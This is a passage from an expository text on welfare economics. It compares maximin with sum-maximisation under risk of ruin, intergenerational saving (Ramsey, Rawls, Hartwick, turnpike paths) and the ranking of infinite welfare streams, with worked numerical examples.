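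A small risk of permanent loss can defeat the long-run argument. Suppose each decision adds 1 unit to the welfare of everyone still taking part, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining each of them. Those who are ruined keep what they have but gain nothing from later decisions. A safe alternative adds 0.5 units and ruins nobody. The risky option has the larger immediate total at every decision. After 2,760 decisions, though, it has ruined 94% of people, and the average person has gained 937 units, compared with 1,380 under the safe option.

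Maximin favours the safe option almost from the start, because anyone ruined by the first decision never has more than 1 unit. A far-sighted planner who maximises the sum also chooses the safe option while more than about 690 decisions remain. Once fewer remain, people have so little left to gain that the planner accepts the risk, which ruins about half of them by the end. Extending the horizon postpones this stage. But if the planner discounts welfare by more than about 0.1% per decision, the risky option has the larger discounted total however long the horizon is.

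Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a similar conflict between discounted gains and survival among firms. Economists had often argued that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profit. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm has random earnings, which it can keep as capital or pay out to investors, and it fails permanently if its capital reaches zero. Profit is the expected discounted value of its payouts.

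A firm that maximises profit sets a limit on its capital. It pays out nothing below the limit and pays out any excess at once. Extra capital makes failure less likely but delays payments to investors, and above the limit the added safety is not worth the delay. Because the firm's capital never rises above the limit, a long enough run of losses can always bring it to zero, and over an endless future such a run is certain to occur. Dutta and Radner prove that the firm fails with probability one and that the expected time until it fails is finite.

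That time can still be very long. Suppose a firm earns 10 per year on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If it starts with as much capital as it is willing to keep, the results are roughly as follows:

| Interest rate | Most capital the firm keeps | Average time until failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 140 years |
| 5% | 36 | 620 years |
| 1% | 53 | 18,000 years |

Other firms can survive for ever. If a firm has average earnings of m per year with variance s, starts with capital y and always pays out w, which is less than m, its chance of never failing is

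1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

If the firm in the table starts with 36 and pays out 5 a year, it has a 97% chance of surviving for ever. But at an interest rate of 5%, its payouts are worth only about 98 to investors, compared with 200 if it maximised profit. The firm is most likely to survive if it never pays out anything, but then it is worthless to its investors.

Dutta and Radner also let firms choose how much risk to take. With almost no capital left, a profit-maximising firm picks the same ratio of average earnings to variance as a firm that cares only about survival. When its capital is near the upper limit, it chooses the highest average earnings, even if they come with much more risk. The same objective can therefore make a firm cautious when it is close to ruin and willing to take risks when it has more capital.

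Investors may still finance firms that don't maximise profit. A very productive firm can offer the market rate of return even if it retains more of its earnings than a profit-maximiser would. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all long-term survivors will be firms that did not maximise profit.

### What carries over to a society

A society can also run down its reserves, such as savings, fertile soil or stored grain, to raise welfare today. If it maximises a discounted sum, it may accept a policy that it knows will end in collapse, because a distant collapse has little weight. Dutta and Radner's result is also a reason not to judge an objective by looking at which societies have lasted. The survivors may have given up a great deal of welfare to build reserves, just as the longest-lived firms need not be the ones that gave their investors the most.

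But investors survive the failure of a firm and keep whatever it has paid them. They can invest that money in another firm, and new firms replace those that fail. People have no such protection if their society collapses, and if humanity becomes extinct, nobody is left to start again. A government, however, can avoid bankruptcy in ways the model rules out, such as raising taxes or receiving aid from abroad. The certainty of failure also depends on discounting. In the table, the firm becomes far safer as the interest rate approaches zero.

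The model cannot be used to compare maximin with the sum directly, because a single firm has no worst-off member. A policy of survival could preserve a society in which some people live very badly, so a guarantee against collapse is not enough to satisfy maximin across individuals. In the example of risky decisions, society continues for a long time while the decisions ruin one person after another.

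### Which dynamics bring the objectives together

The two objectives come to favour the same policy when shocks are additive, people can recover from them and luck is independent from one decision to the next. Each person's expected total gain then grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the shortfall from bad luck grows only with the square root of that number. If shocks multiply, people must also share their wealth for the objectives to agree. With complete sharing, everyone has the same wealth, so any policy that raises the average also raises the lowest level.

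When losses persist, the two objectives diverge because every decision widens the gap between the losers and the average. They diverge even faster when shocks compound separately for each person, because the gap then grows exponentially. Shocks that hit everyone equally leave no gap between people. The disagreement is then about risk, between a planner who maximises the expected total and one who wants to protect everyone from the worst outcome.

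Irreversible losses can make the two objectives agree or disagree. A patient planner who maximises the sum has a reason to avoid them, because everyone who suffers one loses a long series of future gains, so this planner will often prefer the policy that maximin ranks higher. With a short horizon or a high enough discount rate, those gains count for little, and the planner may accept policies that ruin more and more people, while maximin still ranks the safe option higher.

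## Saving for later generations

When a society saves for the distant future, the people who consume less are usually dead before others benefit. To focus on this conflict, economists often treat each generation as a single person, which leaves out inequality among people alive at the same time.

Suppose the first generation inherits a stock of 100. It can consume any part of the stock, and whatever it leaves grows by half before the next generation inherits it. If it consumes 40, for example, the next generation inherits 60 × 1.5 = 90. A unit of consumption for the second generation therefore uses up only 1/1.5 units of the original stock, and a unit for the third uses up 1/1.5². If c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on are the amounts that successive generations consume, a plan that uses the whole stock satisfies

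c₁ + c₂/1.5 + c₃/1.5² + … = 100,

with one term for each of the T generations.

### How the horizon changes what the first generation gets

Under maximin every generation consumes the same amount, because if one consumed more than another, the planner could shift some consumption to the one with less. With two generations, the first consumes 60 and leaves 40, which grows to 60 for the second.

The sum depends on how welfare rises with consumption. Economists often assume that welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The planner then sets aside an equal part of the original stock, 100/T, for each generation. Later generations consume more because their parts have longer to grow.

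| Generations (T) | Maximin, each generation | Sum, first generation | Sum, last generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 20 | 101 |
| 10 | 33.9 | 10 | 384 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 5 | 11,084 |
| No end | 33.3 | 0 | – |

Under maximin, consumption settles at 33.3, a third of the stock, because the remaining 66.7 grows back to 100. Extending the horizon from ten generations to an endless future lowers each generation's consumption by only about half a unit under maximin, but reduces the first generation's consumption to zero under sum-maximisation.

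The horizon also affects how the sum ranks two fixed plans. Suppose every generation consumes a fifth of its stock instead of a third. Consumption then starts at 20 and rises by 20% each generation. Total welfare is lower than under the constant 33.3 for the first six generations and higher from the seventh. If every generation consumes only a tenth, total welfare doesn't overtake that of the constant plan until the tenth generation, but it eventually exceeds that of both other plans. A thriftier plan always gives a higher total over a long enough horizon, yet saving everything leaves nobody anything to consume. The worst-off generation does best under the constant plan at every horizon.

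Maximising the sum requires this much saving from the first generation partly because welfare is taken to be the logarithm of consumption. If welfare is instead −1/c, which gives more weight to poor generations than the logarithm does and corresponds to the power mean with p = −1, the first generation gets 21.1 when there are ten generations and 18.4 when there are infinitely many. If welfare is proportional to consumption, the first generation gets nothing even when there are only two, because its 100 would become 150 for the second if saved.

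### A poor society that stays poor

If the first generation gives up one unit, the stock it leaves is 1.5 units larger and every later generation can consume half a unit more, forever. Maximin rules this out because the first generation would become the worst off.

This matters most when the starting point is low. If the only just rate of saving is zero, a society that starts poor stays poor. A society with a stock of 3 instead of 100 would consume 1 in every generation, even if 1 were barely enough to live on. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, credit both Rawls and the economist Robert Solow with pointing out this consequence.

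One of Arrow's two qualifications to this result concerns population growth. If population grows, zero saving leaves less capital per person, so maximin requires enough saving to keep capital per person constant. The required saving rate is the population growth rate times the ratio of capital to yearly output. With population growth of 1% a year and capital worth three years' output, a society would save 3% of its income.

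Technical progress has the opposite effect. If inventions give every generation after the first an extra 20 units, maximin gives each generation 46.7 units, and the first generation reaches that level by running the stock down from 100 to 80. Later generations live on the smaller stock and the inventions. Under maximin, then, a planner who expects progress to continue should leave less capital than the present generation inherited.

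### How much the sum can demand

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it counts future welfare equally with present welfare. He considered discounting future welfare "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. To avoid comparing infinite totals, he assumed that welfare has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it.

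Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved per year, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of consumption, should equal Bliss minus the present level of welfare. He credited John Maynard Keynes with a simple explanation. Suppose a nation plans to save z pounds this year. If it saves one pound less, it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/z of a year late, so it spends that much less time at Bliss and that much more at its present level. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the benefit of spending the pound.

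Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that has £500 a year. He gave welfare the value 3 at a consumption of £200 and 8 at Bliss. At £200, an extra pound of consumption adds about 1/60 to welfare. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, its saving times the value of an extra pound is 300/60 = 5, which equals the gap between its current welfare and Bliss, as the rule requires. The family should therefore save about 60% of its income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

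Economists still get very high figures. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Partha Dasgupta considers an economy where capital earns 5% a year however much there is. The best share of income to save is then

(0.05 − δ) / (0.05σ),

where δ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts welfare and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. (The logarithm has a σ of 1.) Dasgupta takes values of δ and σ from three economists' work on climate change:

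| Economist | δ | σ | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| William Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Nicholas Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

Dasgupta finds a saving rate of 98% outlandish, especially since the formula gives the same rate for a very poor society. He cites the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who warned against settling on a discount rate of zero before checking what it implies. A defender of the undiscounted sum could answer that the fault lies in Dasgupta's model, which overstates the benefits of saving by assuming that returns on capital never diminish.

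Discounting reduces saving, but it can reduce it too much. In the stock example with an endless future, a planner with logarithmic welfare and a discount factor of δ per generation lets each generation consume a share 1 − δ of its stock. With a factor of 0.9, consumption starts at 10 and rises by 35% each generation. With a factor of 0.5, it starts at 50 and shrinks towards zero. With a factor of 2/3, every generation consumes 33.3, as under maximin. If a generation lasts 30 years, a factor of 2/3 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.4% a year, the same as the stock's growth rate. Arrow thought discounted sums were closer to common sense than undiscounted ones, but saw no firm foundation for them.

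### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls did not apply maximin between generations. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, explains that the difference principle rests on reciprocity, so the better-off may gain only if the worst-off gain too. Later generations can do nothing for earlier ones, so saving could never meet this condition. Yet Rawls also thought it wrong for one generation to consume everything, even for the sake of its own poor.

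Rawls proposed a separate just savings principle with two phases. In the accumulation phase, each generation saves a share of its income that rises as society grows richer and saving becomes less of a burden. The steady phase begins once just institutions are firmly in place, and each generation then only has to preserve those institutions and the resources they need. The principle takes priority over the difference principle, so a society may not skip the required saving to raise the incomes of its poorest members. Basic liberties and fair opportunity take priority over both.

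Rawls never gave saving rates, but we can use the stock of 100 to illustrate the pattern. Suppose just institutions need a stock of 120. The first three generations might consume 30, 31 and 31, which raises the stock to 105, then 111, then 120. Every later generation can consume 40. The lowest consumption is 30, slightly below the 33.3 of maximin but far above what the undiscounted sum leaves the first generation when welfare is logarithmic. Saving stops once the stock reaches 120, although each further unit saved would give every later generation half a unit more. Rawls accepted this because he didn't think a just society needed a high standard of living.

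Rawls had trouble explaining why the parties in the original position would agree to save. In 1971 he supposed that they represented family lines and cared about their descendants. Arrow asked why the parties should have family feelings but no national or tribal ones. He added that if family ties were the only reason to provide for the future, only people with children should pay for schools and public construction. The philosopher Jane English objected that Rawls had built his conclusion into his premises.

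Rawls later dropped the family lines and instead required the parties to choose a savings schedule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This works for anyone who has predecessors, but the first generation to save gives something up and receives nothing.

Picchio tries to close this gap by arguing that the parties should follow maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. In his example, every generation has an income of 2 without saving. With saving, the first has 1, the second 3, and all later ones 5. The parties don't know which generation they belong to or how many there will be. They have a lot to gain from saving, and Picchio thinks even the first generation's position would be tolerable, because the principle keeps early saving low. He concludes that they would take the chance of getting 5.

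But they don't need maximax to reach that conclusion. If they gave equal weight to just the first four generations, they would expect 3.5 with saving and 2 without. Maximax on its own would also support far harsher plans. In the stock example with ten generations, it would give the last generation 3,844 and the others nothing. Picchio's condition that nobody should end up in a position they could hardly accept prevents this. It resembles the guaranteed minimum that many people prefer to maximin within a generation.

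Picchio also argues that parties who could choose among more savings principles would prefer one that required growth to continue indefinitely, a result Rawls wanted to avoid. Rawls's theory can also support the opposite conclusion. If the difference principle governs the steady phase, a society that keeps adding to its capital is unfair to its poorest members, since it could have used those resources to help them.

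Steven Wall, according to Picchio, bases both the difference principle and saving on giving the worse-off priority, but not absolute priority. The earlier case with welfare of −1/c shows how this can justify saving, since the first generation's consumption falls to 18.4 and consumption then grows by about 22% per generation. But Picchio thinks Rawls based the difference principle on reciprocity. If so, Wall's approach replaces Rawls's theory instead of completing it.

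### When parents care about their children

In the 1970s, Arrow, Dasgupta and Riley worked out what maximin requires if each generation's welfare depends partly on how its children live. If a generation's welfare is the logarithm of its own consumption plus 0.8 times the logarithm of its children's, the maximin plan in the stock example alternates between consumption of 30.9 for odd-numbered generations and 37.0 for even-numbered ones.

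The first generation wants to save because each unit it leaves becomes 1.5 units for its children, and 1.5 × 0.8 is more than 1. Its saving raises the stock to 103.7. The second generation is now better off than the first, so maximin gives no weight to its wish to help its own children as long as the third generation is no worse off than the first. The second generation consumes the extra stock, and the third starts again from 100. Every generation is still better off than if all of them consumed 33.3. Those that consume 30.9 are as well off as if they and their children each consumed 33.5, and for those that consume 37.0 the equivalent is 34.2.

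The plan is time-inconsistent: a later generation applying the same objective would abandon it. The second generation inherits 103.7 and, looking only at itself and its descendants, faces the same problem the first did. It therefore consumes 32.0 instead of the planned 37.0 and saves more for its own children. If every generation does this, consumption rises by 3.7% from one generation to the next.

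This leaves the first generation worse off. It gave up about 2.5 units so that its children could have 37.0, but they have only 32.0. By its own standard, it is as well off as if it and its children had 31.4 each, which is worse than if nobody had saved for their children.

According to *Intertemporal Justice* on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, Arrow doubted that the saw-tooth path matched any intuitive idea of justice. Suga and Udagawa nevertheless show that it is the only path that satisfies three requirements. The first extends Hammond equity, the axiom that favours the worse-off of two people, to groups of successive generations. The original axiom does not cover this case directly, because giving one generation more consumption also raises its parents' welfare. The other two requirements are that a best path exists and that a change which benefits everyone is an improvement.

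In 1978 the economist Guillermo Calvo assumed instead that parents care about their children's whole welfare, which includes the children's concern for the grandchildren, and so on. Time inconsistency is still possible under this assumption, but in a standard growth model he found a solution that later generations would keep to.

In the stock example, suppose each generation gives its children's whole welfare a weight of 0.8. The first generation then prefers that every generation consume a fifth of the stock, so that consumption runs 20, 24, 28.8 and so on. Every later generation is better off than the first under this plan, so the plan that is best for the first is also the maximin plan. The second generation inherits 120 and faces the same choice on a larger scale, so it has no reason to change the plan.

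This plan also maximises a discounted sum with a factor of 0.8, which fits Arrow's remark that family feeling has much the same effect as discounting. The poorest generation now consumes 20 instead of 33.3, so counting concern for descendants as part of welfare removes much of the protection that maximin gave the first generation's standard of living.

### Living on a resource that runs out

Unlike the stock in these examples, oil and gas do not grow back. Mitra, Asheim and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model*, point out that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without serious climate change is also exhaustible over the very long run.

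In the simplest case, the resource is a stock of 100 that never grows. With T generations, maximin gives each 100/T. Maximising the sum does the same if extra consumption is worth less to those who already have more. The two objectives then agree at every finite horizon, so they disagree about the earlier stock only because it grows. Without growth, however, a longer horizon reduces the maximin level towards zero. With an infinite horizon, equal shares would be zero, and the undiscounted sum has no best plan.

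Capital can change this if it can replace the resource in production. In 1974, Solow studied an economy whose output is

kᵃrᵇ,

where k is capital, r is the amount of the resource used per year, and a and b measure how strongly output responds to each. People can consume the output or turn it into more capital. Solow proved that some positive level of consumption can last for ever if a is greater than b, but not if a is smaller. Mitra and colleagues' results also rule it out when the two are equal.

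Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, found the saving rule that keeps consumption constant, which is for society to invest all its resource rents each year. These rents are the amount of the resource used multiplied by what the last unit adds to output. With this production function, they are always a share b of output.

For example, suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.2, and society starts with 100 units of capital and 500 of the resource. It can produce 10 units a year for ever, consuming 8 and investing 2:

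| Year | Capital | Resource used per year | Resource left | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 500 | 8 |
| 50 | 200 | 2.5 | 250 | 8 |
| 450 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 8 |

Each time capital doubles, the resource needed per year falls to a quarter. The next doubling takes twice as long, so it uses half as much of the resource as the one before, and total use never exceeds 500. If a and b were equal, the yearly need would only halve. Each doubling would then use the same amount, and any stock would eventually run out.

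Hartwick's rule doesn't specify how much consumption a society can sustain. If this society tried to consume 10 a year instead of 8, it would need more than 1,200 units of the resource. It would run out after about 28 years even if it invested all its rents every year.

Mitra and colleagues show why the rule is nevertheless the right one for sustaining a level of consumption. For any given level, it builds the most capital per unit of the resource used up, so if a society that follows it runs out of the resource, no other way of sustaining that level would have worked either. They use this result to extend Solow's condition to many other production functions. The extended condition is checked by adding up the resource required for each further unit of capital, as capital grows without limit, and seeing whether the initial stock covers the total for some positive level of consumption.

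These results assume that capital never wears out and can replace the resource without limit. A real economy needs some materials and energy however many machines it has, so the constant path may be too optimistic over very long periods.

Dasgupta reports that maximising the sum of welfare in this kind of economy gives opposite results depending on whether the planner discounts. With a constant positive discount rate, consumption eventually falls towards zero. Without discounting, consumption can rise indefinitely, provided a positive level can be sustained. In the earlier discussion of growth, the objection to maximin was that it left later generations no better off than the first, but here it protects them from the much worse outcome of maximising a discounted sum.

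### A middle stretch near the best steady state

The stock example also assumes that returns never diminish, so saving more always yields a net gain. Suppose we keep the starting stock of 100, but an amount x left behind becomes 20√x for the next generation. Leaving 25 then gives the next generation 100, and leaving 100 gives it 200. A society that inherits 200 can consume 100 and leave 100 in every generation. This is the best steady state, because no higher consumption can continue for ever.

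With logarithmic welfare, the plan with the largest undiscounted sum gives the following consumption:

| Generation | T = 10 | T = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 71 | 71 |
| Third | 84 | 84 |
| Fifth | 97 | 96 |
| Third from last | 109 | 109 |
| Second from last | 120 | 121 |
| Last | 155 | 155 |
| Number within 5% of 100 | 3 | 23 |

At either horizon, only seven generations are more than 5% away from the best steady state, four at the beginning and three at the end. With 100 generations, there would still be only seven.

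Economists call this a turnpike, after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long journey, the fastest route is to drive to the motorway, stay on it for most of the way, and leave near the destination. But *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) quotes the original version of the comparison, which adds that the best route between two nearby places may never touch the motorway. With two generations, for instance, consumption is 67 and then 115, and society never comes close to the steady state.

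*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) traces the idea back to Ramsey. He considered someone who lives for a limited time and wants to leave a certain amount to their heirs. If the time is short and the bequest is larger than their initial wealth, they save throughout. If the time is long, they save at first and spend freely later, which Ramsey called "splashing".

Radner, in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, proved a version of the turnpike theorem for a planner who cares only about where the economy ends up. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to balanced growth except for a number of periods that does not depend on the horizon. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other planning problems. According to *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), the turnpike can be more general than a steady state.

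Maximin has no such middle stretch over an endless future. If the stock starts at 100, every generation consumes 75 and leaves 25, which grows back to 100. Under sum-maximisation, only the first two generations consume less than 75. If the stock starts at 36, maximin gives every generation about 33, while maximising the sum over a long horizon raises consumption to about 95 by the sixth generation. A low starting stock therefore reduces consumption for only a few generations under sum-maximisation, but for all of them under maximin.

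Diminishing returns also reduce the sacrifice that maximising the sum requires of the first generation. That generation gets 67 when there are two generations and 50 when there are ten or infinitely many, instead of the zero it got when the stock always grew by half. So a longer horizon does not necessarily make the sacrifice extreme. In this example, the return on saving falls until further accumulation would reduce the consumption that society can sustain.

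The last few generations consume so much because the planner gives no value to anything after T. If people will live beyond that date, the planner should leave them something, but, as Dasgupta notes, deciding how much requires assessing the world after T, so the horizon was too short. Early decisions hardly depend on the amount left. The HET Website's *Optimal Growth* describes how the best path comes to resemble the infinite-horizon path as the horizon lengthens. In the example, the first generation's consumption with ten generations is within a tenth of a unit of its consumption with an infinite horizon.

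The final years are a much less reliable guide. In the ten-generation plan, the last generation consumes 155, the highest level of any generation, but leaves nothing for those who come after.

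## Ranking welfare streams that never end

Economists often avoid choosing a final date by assuming that generations follow one another for ever. A welfare stream is then an endless list of numbers, one for each generation, and the usual ways of scoring a finite list can fail to distinguish a good stream from a bad one.

### How the usual scores fail

The welfare stream (2, 1, 1, 1, …) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, …) for one generation and worse for none, but both totals grow without limit, so the sum does not rank either above the other. For the same reason, it does not rank (100, 100, 100, …) above (1, 1, 1, …).

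A welfare stream that never ends may have no minimum for maximin to compare. In the stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …), every generation is better off than the next, so no generation is the worst off. The natural substitute is the infimum, the largest number that no generation's welfare falls below. The infimum here is 0, but (0, 0, 0, …) also has an infimum of 0, so the two streams tie even though every generation is better off in the first. Leximin cannot break this tie in the usual way, because it starts by comparing the worst-off generations and the first stream has none.

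The long-run growth rate is unaffected by losses over any finite number of periods, however large. Suppose one policy adds 1 unit to a stock of welfare each period. A second policy removes 1,000 units per period for a million periods, then adds 1 per period. Both have a long-run growth rate of 1 unit per period, but the second stays about a billion units behind forever.

A discounted total ranks all four pairs correctly, but only by giving distant generations almost no weight.

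### Comparing totals at every long horizon

The overtaking criterion replaces each stream's infinite total with its totals up to every finite horizon T. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long, 2007) credits the criterion to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1965) and David Gale (1967). One stream overtakes another if its total is larger at every horizon from some point on. Under the closely related catching-up criterion, a stream is at least as good as another if its total is at least as large at every horizon from some point on.

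Of the earlier policies, R overtakes U because R's total is larger at T = 8 and at every later horizon. The ranking would be the same for any finite number of early periods in which U leads.

Some pairs have no last crossing. Take the streams

(2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …).

The second stream is the first delayed by one generation, with a 1 in front. The cumulative totals of the first stream are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and so on, and those of the second are 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 and so on. The first stream's total is higher at every odd horizon and the second's at every even one, so neither criterion ranks them.

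The two criteria can also give different rankings. The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) are 1, 1, 2, 2, … and those of (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are 0, 1, 1, 2, …. The first stream's total is never lower, so it is better by the catching-up criterion. But it does not overtake the second, because the totals are equal at every even horizon.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that overtaking leaves most pairs unranked. If every generation's welfare in both streams is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the gap between the two totals keeps changing sign, like a gambler's net winnings in an endless fair game. The patient limit, another criterion Zame lists, ranks one stream higher if its discounted total is larger for every discount factor close enough to 1. It does rank the earlier pair, placing the undelayed stream above the delayed one, but it also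 leaves most pairs unranked.

Overtaking is more useful for comparing saving plans than random streams, because saving plans are more orderly. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, the infinite-horizon plan, in which consumption starts at 50 and rises towards 100, overtakes every other feasible plan. When the stock always grows by half and welfare is the logarithm of consumption, there is no best plan, because for any plan there is a thriftier one that overtakes it.

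Overtaking also depends on the order of the generations. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …) both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we could turn one into the other by reordering the generations. But the first overtakes the second because its 1s come more often. The philosopher Krister Segerberg raised this problem in 1976 with a version of Pascal who expects to spend each day of eternity in either heaven (1) or hell (0). It is unclear whether he should care how often the good days come if he will have infinitely many of both.

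No criterion can rank all rearrangements of a stream as equally good and still satisfy strong Pareto. Raising the second number in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) to 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which is better by strong Pareto but is also a rearrangement of the original stream. Most economists therefore require impartiality only when finitely many generations change places.

### Leximin without a last generation

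*Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2008) gives a method for extending finite rankings to infinite streams that works for both leximin and the sum. In its simplest form, the leximin counterpart of overtaking ranks one stream above another if its first T generations rank higher under leximin for every T from some point on.

This version of leximin ranks (1, 5, 5, 5, …) below (2, 2, 2, 2, …), although the first stream has the larger total from T = 2 onward and so overtakes the second. Like maximin, it therefore rules out saving that would make the first generation the worst off.

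Leximin also leaves some pairs unranked when both streams keep reaching new lows. An example is

(1, 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/5, 1/5, …) and (2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, …).

The second stream is ahead at T = 1. The first is ahead at T = 2, when its lowest level is 1 and the second's is 1/2, but it falls behind again at T = 3, when its lowest level drops to 1/3. The lead continues to change with every generation.

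### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A more ingenious rule might seem able to rank these remaining pairs. Economists have studied whether any ranking can satisfy the following conditions:

- Completeness and transitivity: the ranking compares every pair of streams, and does so consistently.
- Anonymity: if two generations exchange welfare levels, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.
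- Strong Pareto: if a change helps at least one generation and harms none, the new stream is better.

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that such a ranking cannot be continuous. Continuity means that if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as x, and the sequence approaches a stream y so that the largest difference for any generation shrinks to zero, then y is also at least as good as x. The overtaking criterion, though incomplete, shows how continuity can fail. The stream (0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, …) overtakes (1, 0, 0, 0, …) at T = 102. If we replace 0.01 with a smaller positive number, it still overtakes, only later. But if we replace it with 0, the first generation's loss brings no benefit and the ranking reverses. Diamond's theorem does not rule out rankings with such jumps.

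In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no formula can give each stream a single number so that better streams always get higher numbers, even if we allow jumps. Streams of 0s and 1s are enough to show why:

1. Assign a different fraction between 0 and 1 to each generation, so that every such fraction belongs to someone. For any number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives 1 to every generation whose fraction is below p, and 0 to the rest.
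2. Raise one of the 0s in x(p) to 1, and call the result y(p). By strong Pareto, y(p) has a higher score than x(p), so there is a gap between the two scores.
3. If q is larger than p, then x(q) gives 1 to infinitely many generations that have 0 in x(p). We can exchange the extra 1 in y(p) with one of those 0s if necessary, which does not affect its score. Then x(q) is better than y(p) by strong Pareto, so the gap for q lies entirely above the gap for p.
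4. Every gap contains a fraction, and the gaps do not overlap, so each p would have its own fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such scores exist.

The theorem rules out scores but not rankings. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already proved in 1980 that complete rankings with all the listed properties exist. He took the partial ranking determined by anonymity and strong Pareto and extended it to all pairs using a general theorem, which guarantees that an extension exists but does not show how to construct one.

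Zame shows that this drawback is unavoidable. If welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, mathematicians cannot prove that a suitable ranking exists without the full axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. They also cannot prove that any particular formula defines such a ranking. Luc Lauwers (2010) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set, which mathematicians also do not know how to construct explicitly. A planner could therefore know that a complete and impartial ranking exists but be unable to use it.

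Zame also claimed that in any such ranking, the two streams in almost every pair must be equally good. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) disproved this by modifying Svensson's argument to obtain a ranking in which one stream is strictly better in almost every pair. The mistake does not affect Zame's other theorems, so nobody could write down even a ranking this decisive.

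Asheim (2010), in *Intergenerational Equity*, concludes that we must either accept an incomplete ranking or compromise on equal treatment and on sensitivity to every generation's interests. Two papers from 2026 make this choice more precise. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, weaken the Pareto condition so that one stream must rank above another only if it is worse for no generation and better for all but finitely many.

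If welfare levels are whole numbers from 1 upwards, an explicit score can satisfy this condition and anonymity. It is based on a version of leximin that counts the generations at each welfare level. The stream with fewer generations at level 1 is better. If the counts are equal, we compare the counts at level 2, and so on, stopping at the first level that infinitely many generations have. However, this means (2, 9, 2, 9, …) ties with (2, 2, 2, 2, …), even though half the generations are 7 units better off in the first stream. No such score exists if the possible levels include a sequence that continues without end both upwards and downwards, as they do when any value between 0 and 1 is possible.

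In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) keep strong Pareto and a strict form of Hammond equity but drop anonymity. With the same whole-number levels, they describe an explicit complete ranking. It depends on the first generation that has level 1 in one stream but not in the other, and the stream in which that generation is better off ranks higher. If there is no such generation, the same comparison is made at level 2, and so on. Thus (2, 1, 1, 1, …) ranks above (1, 2, 2, 2, …), so one unit for the first generation outweighs one unit for every later generation. They also show that if levels can keep falling for ever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a complete ranking again yields a non-Ramsey set whenever it satisfies this equity condition and never ranks a stream lower because people's welfare has risen.

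### Adding the minimum to a discounted total

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long give up equal treatment of generations but protect the worst-off. Their mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion is a weighted average of the lowest welfare level and the discounted total. If m is the lowest level (or the infimum), θ is the weight on it, and δ is the discount factor, we can write the score as

θm + (1 − θ)(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

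Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ puts both parts on the same scale, so a stream with constant welfare u has a score of u whatever θ is.

Ha-Huy and Nguyen (2019), in *Saving and dissaving under Ramsey-Rawls criterion*, worked out what this criterion implies for saving. When capital is productive enough for the discounted plan to grow, the mixed plan starts with several generations at the same level of consumption. They save enough for the stock to grow, and later generations then follow the usual discounted plan. We can apply their solution to the earlier stock of 100 that grows by half each generation. With logarithmic welfare and a discount factor of 0.9, the results are:

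| Weight on the lowest level | Lowest consumption | Generations at that level | Tenth generation's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discounted sum) | 10.0 | 1 | 149 |
| 10% | 16.3 | 2 | 134 |
| 50% | 26.8 | 6 | 74 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12 | 33 |
| 100% (maximin) | 33.3 | all | 33 |

A weight of only 10% raises the first generation's consumption by more than 60% and reduces the tenth's by about 10%. At any weight below 100%, consumption eventually rises by 35% per generation, so a poor society does not stay poor, as it would under maximin.

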